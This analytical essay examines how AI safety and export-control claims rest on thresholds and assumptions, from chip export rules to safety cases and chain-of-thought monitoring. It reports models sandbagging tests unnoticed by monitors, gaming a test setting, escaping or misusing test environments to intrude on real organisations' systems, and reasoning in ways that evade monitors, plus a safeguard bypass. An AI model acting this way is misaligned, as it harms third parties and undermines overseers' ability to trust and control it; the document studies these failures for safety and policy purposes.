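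In January 2026 the bureau put the new policy into a rule, agreeing to consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with the same processing performance as the H800 in the table and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The bureau now limited memory speed as well, but it set the limits high enough to make a chip with almost seven times the processing performance of the H20 eligible. Exporters also had to meet conditions that had little to do with the chip's design, including checks on customers, testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on the volume sent to China.

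Nvidia cannot change these thresholds, so they bind it. But the executive branch can raise or lower them even when the chips stay the same, and it has done both. Some members of Congress wanted more control, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales.

### Older lithography and 7-nanometre chips

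The controls also cover the machines that make chips. Almost all the machines added in 2023 are used only to make logic chips that have non-planar transistors or belong to the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations and no longer measure any particular part of a chip.

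The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has not let it ship any to China. Chinese manufacturers had older machines that use 193-nanometre light. Many people assumed these older machines could not make 7-nanometre chips, at least not in useful numbers.

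That was already false as a statement about physics, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips with the older light in 2018. It used multiple patterning, in which a manufacturer prints one layer in several passes, each adding some of the lines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, so the chips cost more and a larger share of them are defective. In 2022 the research company TechInsights found a 7-nanometre-class chip from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in a Bitcoin-mining machine. In September 2023 it found a more complex one in Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone. That month Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale".

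Raimondo's remark was about quantity, which was the better question. A commenter on the 2022 rule had told the bureau that China would probably be able to make the more advanced chips it needed, but more slowly and at great cost. The older machines made production expensive, and cost limits how many AI chips a country can build. But this kind of limit weakens as engineers gain experience. By December 2025 TechInsights had identified a further SMIC process in another Huawei phone chip, though it was still less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

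### An encryption rule that asks whether a limit will last

A rule can also depend on how hard a limit is to change, as US export rules on encryption have for decades. These rules place lighter controls on mass-market products such as ordinary phones and messaging apps. To qualify, a product must be generally available to the public through ordinary retail channels, and users must be able to install it without much help from the supplier but not be able to change its cryptographic functions easily.

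That last condition tests how long an architecture-based assurance will last. A government that approves a product's encryption wants the product to stay as it was when approved. If buyers can easily swap in a different encryption method, they can end up with a product the government didn't approve. A messaging app with fixed, built-in encryption would normally pass, but a kit that lets customers add their own encryption would not.

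"Easily" is vaguer than 4,800, so exporters may find it harder to tell whether a product is controlled. But a company can't avoid the control by reducing one figure by a few per cent. The test's main weakness is that it covers only changes made by the user. A maker could change the encryption in an update, as Apple could have changed the limits on passcode guesses. The 2022 chip rule was broader because "programmable to have" covered changes by anyone.

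An AI model that customers use over a network would probably pass a similar test, because they cannot easily remove its safeguards. An open-weight model would fail, because users can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

A product that passes the encryption test can still fall under the chip controls. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a separate entry for mass-market encryption products that contain sufficiently powerful chips.

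### Kill switches and location checks

Thresholds don't help once a smuggler has moved a chip from a permitted country to a forbidden one. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require, within six months of becoming law, that export-controlled chips have a way of verifying their location. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, and mentioned calls in Congress for chip tracking.

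Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished this from features the owner controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone.

The first half of Reber's statement is a factual claim about existing chips that outsiders can't easily verify, and the second half is an opinion about future ones. Neither is a binding promise about what Nvidia will do, and Congress could require the company to add the features it says it leaves out.

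However, checking a chip's location does not require a way to turn the chip off. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply together take no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, this would rule out mainland China. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. This distance limit is one of the few claims in chip security that depend on a law of nature, but it also assumes nobody has extracted the key and put it in another device.

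In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. Honest customers might find it useful for managing their equipment, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory, and whether the checks are voluntary or compulsory matters more than how they work.

### Controlling the chip or controlling its use

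The best argument for technical thresholds is that an exporter can apply them before shipping anything. The exporter can calculate a chip's total processing performance from its datasheet, but nobody can predict what a buyer will do with the chip two years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier limits on Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes depended on use, and generally applied only if the American involved knew about the forbidden use. China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military, known as military-civil fusion, made it hard to know how a buyer would use the technology.

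Thresholds can also take effect quickly. When companies asked for more time to prepare, the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

These technical limits are less clear than their defenders suggest. Commenters on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The bureau rejected the first complaint but accepted the second, which is one reason it wrote the new formula. Even in the 2023 document, the bureau mistakenly told a commenter that it was keeping the link-speed test, but the thresholds it adopted do not include one.

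The argument for controlling how chips are used is that the harm comes from their use. One commenter pointed out that Chinese military systems mostly run on older chips, which the thresholds don't affect. The bureau conceded that this was true of some weapons but said that the most advanced ones, such as hypersonic missiles, depend on advanced chips. Thresholds also restrict harmless buyers. To spare some of them, the bureau exempted chips with a performance below 4,800 if they were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This exemption rests on a judgment about intended use, which depends partly on how the manufacturer advertises the chip.

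The bureau has used both methods since 2022, when it also restricted chips intended for Chinese supercomputers, whatever their individual speed. Neither method works well for a chip that never enters China. In 2023 the bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to this kind of remote use.

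For physical chips, thresholds are a better first filter than end-use rules, which depend on knowledge exporters usually don't have. But thresholds work only if someone keeps checking them against the harm they are meant to prevent. The bureau took a year to respond to the A800 and about a year and a half to restrict the H20.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without using a technical threshold. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations. The claim that Fable 5 was safe for general use therefore depended largely on its safeguards, and Anthropic had said at the launch that no such safeguards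 were perfect.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about it on 11 June. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An export-control order followed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it.

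Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order did not require cutting off American users, who lost access because of how Anthropic's service was built.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could use such methods to get around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results as those in Amazon's report. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but if its account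 is accurate, the bypass was a poor reason for an emergency order against these two models alone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to Bove. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to tell it quickly about significant bypasses.

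Anthropic had written on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later called for binding regulation of all frontier developers, and proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Scoring would require more judgment than applying a chip formula. But the first criterion compares a model with existing tools, so the standard would shift as those tools improved, without anyone having to update a number.

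## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or cannot reach the outside

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned the safeguards around a model that could help with cyberattacks. A developer is in a stronger position if it can show that its model would do little to help an attacker even without safeguards, because bypassing them would then matter much less. In 2024 developers mostly relied on such claims when releasing models. But these claims depend on tests, and a test shows only what one model did with the tools and time the testers gave it.

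### The steps of an inability argument

Developers can set out these claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI. They distinguished the argument that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (an inability argument) from the argument that it could not cause one given measures such as monitoring (a control argument). OpenAI's claim about cloud deployment is a control argument because it depends on where the model runs.

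Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. Simplified, and with a safety margin added from Clymer and colleagues, it has six steps:

1. The developer names a harm, consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically skilled person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
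2. It chooses tasks to stand in for the harm, since nobody can safely test the model on a real power grid. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
3. It tries to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. Testers improve the instructions, add tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on relevant examples.
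4. It sets a threshold by measuring how well people do without the model. The argument fails if the model lifts the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. It shows a safety margin, for instance by finding that the model also fails at easier versions of the tasks.
6. It concludes that the model cannot give the non-expert this much help during the period of deployment.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing first for the harms that are easiest to cause, reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that models acquire skills in roughly the same order as people. A model could fail at a task that a beginner finds simple and still be useful for a harder one.

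The template also covers kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet. Developers can't write tests for these, so they have to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore depends partly on the developer's promise to do these things, and Goemans and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

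### Why failing a test is weak evidence

A tester can show that a model has an ability with a single success, but showing that it lacks the ability requires ruling out every better way of using the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released that September, calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities". An argument that a model lacks an ability needs an upper bound, and the safety margin has to cover the difference between the two.

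Refusals can easily make a model look less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's 80% threshold, but it had refused to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and a developer that reported only the first would have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge.

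A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. By September 2026 OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI had not found the model doing this on its own.

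Testers usually check for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions. If it quickly becomes good at the task, it probably had most of the ability already. Clymer and colleagues call this method the gold standard for inability arguments but admit that researchers don't understand its assumptions well. It can fail if there are too few examples or if the model would solve the task differently from the people who wrote the solutions. A government with a private collection of software flaws could fine-tune a model on better material than the developer has.

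### How the conclusion expires

Clymer and colleagues state as an explicit premise that the model must remain incapable throughout the "deployment window", the period for which the developer proposes to run it, even as it learns or people modify it. Regulators would have to reassess the system before extending that period. Several ordinary developments can make this premise false before the period ends.

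One is better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, check its work and try again. Testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a task before release, and thousands of users will look for it afterwards.

More computing time has a similar effect. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. They let it run up to 64 helper agents and gave it no advice. It broke into one version of the browser after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. After another 12 hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release, which had more protections.

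Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve a model that is already available. They tested an open-weight model on capture-the-flag exercises and gave a hypothetical attacker the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. The attacker could let the model make more attempts, allow it more steps, rewrite its instructions or train it on its own successes. This improved the model's performance by more than 40% without outside help. A 40% relative gain would take a model from solving half of the exercises to solving about 70%. The result suggests that a developer would need a wide margin to cover even a small effort at improvement, but it does not show that the model became dangerous, because the exercises were far easier than a real attack on infrastructure.

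A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for new techniques and withdraw the model when one makes it dangerous, but it cannot recall a model after releasing the weights (the model's parameters). Goemans and colleagues therefore think that a safety case for an open-weight model needs more foresight. In practice, the developer would have to predict how much other people's tools and training data will improve for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

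Tests also become less useful as models improve. Capture-the-flag exercises were a natural choice for the template in 2024, but by September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal set because its models solved nearly every exercise in it, and the results no longer distinguished a strong model from a stronger one.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability can remain true but become irrelevant when the developer releases a successor. In July OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that no model in that family reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In September the company reached the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The September finding was still true of GPT-6 Astra, but within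 eleven weeks it no longer applied to OpenAI's best model.

### What developers still say their models cannot do

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that safety cases would rely on inability only at first, because models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. This has happened for cyberattacks at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the top two being High and Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the decision to large advances in the model's programming and security skills. On 3 September OpenAI stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. One way to meet it is to find unknown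 flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

"Cannot rule out" means that the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. It doesn't mean that the model has the ability, since a developer with poor tests might have to say this about a harmless model. The phrase is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. OpenAI applied the same approach to biology, where GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds for helping novices create known biological threats. Two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative, so OpenAI treated the model as High "precautionarily" and noted that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

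The outside evidence on cyberattacks was less clear. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only those results might have argued that Astra fell short of the Critical level. OpenAI's and Irregular's tests used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other, but Astra's successes against the browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests matter more here than its failures in Irregular's.

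The table shows where the two companies still relied on inability in late 2026.

| Model | Harm | Developer's conclusion | Main basis for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical | Safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Helping novices create known biological threats | High, as a precaution | Safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Helping experts create new biological threats | Below Critical | Inability |
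| GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | AI self-improvement | Below High | Inability |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Able to help significantly | Safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Replacing the rare expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon | Unable | Inability |

The remaining claims mostly concern the most extreme harms. OpenAI's evidence on new biological threats consists of four prediction tests. OpenAI reports the scores below for GPT-6 Astra. Where it also tested a version trained not to refuse, the score shown is the better of the two.

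| What the model had to predict | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacteria-infecting viruses evolve | 9.40 (lower is better) | Not given | 12.58 |

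These results support OpenAI's conclusion, especially since a version without refusals also fell short on the last three tests. The weakest part of the argument is the link between the tests and the harm. For good reason, none of the tests involves designing a dangerous virus. OpenAI wrote that the thresholds for the three new tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On the gene therapy test, Astra was only 12% below the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested the model, found that it was among the first models able to design workable proteins within the limits of another test.

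OpenAI also used to rely on a test in which the model had to pick which one of five proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored zero, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. This gap is hard to explain if the test measured only biological skill. OpenAI retired the test, mainly because some early versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct answers there were.

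Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace top specialists comes largely from exercises in which experts worked with the model and judged its help. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. One automated test may also have understated the model's ability, because it gave the model about $50 of computing, at Anthropic's prices for the public version, while human participants had two or three hours, worth several hundred dollars in wages. The conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic has reported no outside check of it. The company has begun to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier Anthropic report.

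### What safeguards have to do instead

For harms that models can now help cause, developers have moved from arguing that a model lacks the dangerous ability to arguing that the ability is controlled. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes a public version with extra safeguards.

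*Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 uses classifiers to look for risky requests, which the system can refuse or pass to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Passing a request on is safe only if the older model can't do much harm with it, so this safeguard relies on a smaller inability claim. That claim can also stop being true, for instance if users find better ways to prompt the older model.

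Safeguards can also change from one version of a model to the next, even before release. In late October, the outside tester SecureBio (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*) turned to an early version with its external biology classifiers off and asked for help evading the checks that companies use to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions, but the new version rarely did. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, so the other layers would probably have protected the public even though the model's built-in refusals had nearly disappeared.

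### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by removing dangerous material from its training data. This is attractive for open-weight models because their users can often undo trained-in refusals with a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers first used a list of suspicious terms to flag training documents that might be dangerous, then used a classifier to decide which of those to remove. This takes much less compute than running a classifier on every document. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

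The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text meant to restore the knowledge. That was more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. An attacker only has to change how a model uses what it already knows to undo a refusal, but has to teach a filtered model the subject.

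But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search tool that found one. So *Deep Ignorance* supports the claim that a filtered model doesn't know certain things, but not the claim that it can't help someone who has the right documents. The difference matters more for more capable models, because they are better at understanding and combining what they read.

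A later experiment by Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and fragments from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Filtering worked better on larger models. Their largest model was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. This addresses the worry that large models would learn the subject despite the gaps, though their largest model was still far smaller than those the leading companies sell.

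Filtering is probably the most durable way to keep a model from having a dangerous ability, since it doesn't depend on a classifier that an operator can switch off. It suits biology better than cybersecurity, because much of the knowledge a model needs to attack software is also needed to repair it, and removing that knowledge would make the model a poor programming assistant. The developer also has to repeat the filtering for each successor, and nothing in the method requires it to do so.

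### The test environment that was connected to the internet

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. In a cybersecurity test, the main barrier left is the isolation of the test environment. To prevent harm during the test, they rely on the claim that the model cannot reach the internet, just as developers rely on classifiers and monitoring after release.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the claim of no outside access had been false in some of the company's tests. Claude models in capture-the-flag exercises had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The exercises were built by Irregular, which also tested Astra for OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between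 the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet without either company knowing. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI had reported something similar nine days earlier, which led Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed, and disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. At least some environments had therefore been open months before anyone noticed, while the instructions still described them as they were designed to be.

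The plan to isolate the tests was sound, but the installation was faulty. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Better reasoning about the design would not have revealed the fault, but Anthropic listed checks that could have, such as testing every possible route to the internet before a run, monitoring the runs as they happened, and reading the network logs more carefully. The first of these resembles the test that the Ariane 5 project dropped, because it examines the actual equipment under the conditions of use.

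In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a separate British government test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. A check for open connections would have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration, but it would not have found the flaw in OpenAI's environment, and the British test had no isolation to check.

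Anthropic also changed its account of its own models. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said. One model, Mythos 5, had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger clues that the surroundings were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

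So the models' own judgement was not a reliable second barrier. Anthropic's newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, taking seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The company is cautious about these figures because the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements that outside companies must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements will help only if someone checks each installation, because both companies had believed the faulty environments were isolated.

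## Claims that depend on reading a model's reasoning

Safeguards and isolated test environments can fail without anyone noticing, so developers also watch what their models do. They often do this by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI said its system for reading chains of thought would probably have caught them if it had been running, as Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

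Monitoring a model's written reasoning relies on the claim that a model cannot do long, complicated reasoning without writing some of it down. The claim has a sound basis in how most current models are built, but it is becoming less true.

### Why models reason in text

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. For each new token, the model runs its calculations through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which it then processes along with the rest of the text.

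Suppose a very small transformer has three layers, and each can do one step of arithmetic. A user asks it to start with 5 and then double, subtract 3, double, subtract 3, double and subtract 3. The results are 10, 7, 14, 11, 22 and 19. Each step needs the result of the step before, so the model can't do them all at once. After three layers it has reached 14 and has no layers left. If it writes "14", it can use that number as input to the first layer and go on to reach 19. Anyone reading the text can check the 14.

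Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this idea into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can complete without producing anything a person could interpret. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated that it is at most

```
11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)
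```

For the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662 elementary steps. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer text lets the model do much more calculation in parallel but hardly any more reasoning in sequence without writing it down. The figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure how many of those steps the model uses.

Models learn to write by imitating people, so they mostly use words the way people do, which is also a reason to expect the text to be understandable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) adds that models struggled to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to.

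### The safety claim and the 2025 warning

In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, for signs that it was exploiting flaws in how its programming work was scored. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The result was encouraging because it suggested that a weaker, better-understood model could supervise a stronger one. By April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, called the readability of reasoning "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy".

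The safety claim is that a model cannot carry out a harmful plan that takes a lot of reasoning without revealing it in text. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

- The model needs written text for complex reasoning.
- People can read the text.
- The text reflects the calculation the model really performed.
- The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when it reads about it.
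- Reading the reasoning reveals more than watching the model's actions would.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, points out in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a claim based on reading a model's reasoning doesn't cover harms that take little reasoning. A full safety case would therefore also need an inability argument. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that developers would have to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought. The monitor can also fail for other reasons, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

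In July 2025 about forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a joint warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they also asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability (how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing) and publish the results.

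### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

One threat is a design that lets a model reason at length without words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known published example, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary transformer ends each pass through its layers with a long list of numbers, or vector, and uses it to choose a word. Coconut skips the word and feeds the vector back in as the next input. In the arithmetic example, the model would pass on a vector that somehow represents 14, and "14" would not appear in the text.

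A Coconut model first learns to reason in writing. Training then gradually replaces its written steps with vectors, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes. The method is attractive because a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas writing a word commits the model to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of searching.

If people can't interpret the vectors, a thousand such thoughts in a row would raise the upper limit on opaque serial depth about a thousandfold, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis. A memory that stores unreadable vectors from one conversation to the next could remove the limit entirely.

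Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading developer deploying a model that reasons this way. But in September 2026, news reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. With two loops, the three-layer model in the example could do six layers of calculation and reach 19 without writing anything. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the reports. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that monitoring could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

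### Training pressure on the text

A developer can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior without changing the architecture. If the developer rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may learn to write more acceptable text while behaving as before. OpenAI therefore tries to base rewards only on the results of reasoning.

Keeping training pressure off a model's reasoning is hard to do consistently. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, though it concluded that the effects were probably small. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Pressure can also reach the reasoning indirectly. *Reward Misspecification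 Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on the answer may affect both.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of pressure from that supervision.

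### Stronger models need to write less

A model can also become better at reasoning without writing down its steps, even if its design stays the same. In the arithmetic example, doubling a number and then subtracting 3, and doing this three times, gives the same result as multiplying the number by 8 and subtracting 21. A model that has learned this shortcut needs two steps instead of six, so three layers are enough and it doesn't need to write "14".

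According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems this way if they would take the student about 6 minutes. This roughly sevenfold increase is a serious problem for a claim that hard reasoning has to appear in text, although the times are estimates of difficulty and skill at competition maths doesn't necessarily carry over to planning something harmful.

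At least part of the change seems to come from ordinary progress. Pachocki writes that as OpenAI has improved pretraining, the first stage of training, its models have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning. The assurance that comes from reading a model's reasoning can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up, unlike DJI's geofencing, which the company decided to remove.

### How much monitors can still see

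By late 2026 all three leading developers had reported problems with monitoring their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models.

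AISI's tests produced similar evidence. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so throughout very long texts. AISI had no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

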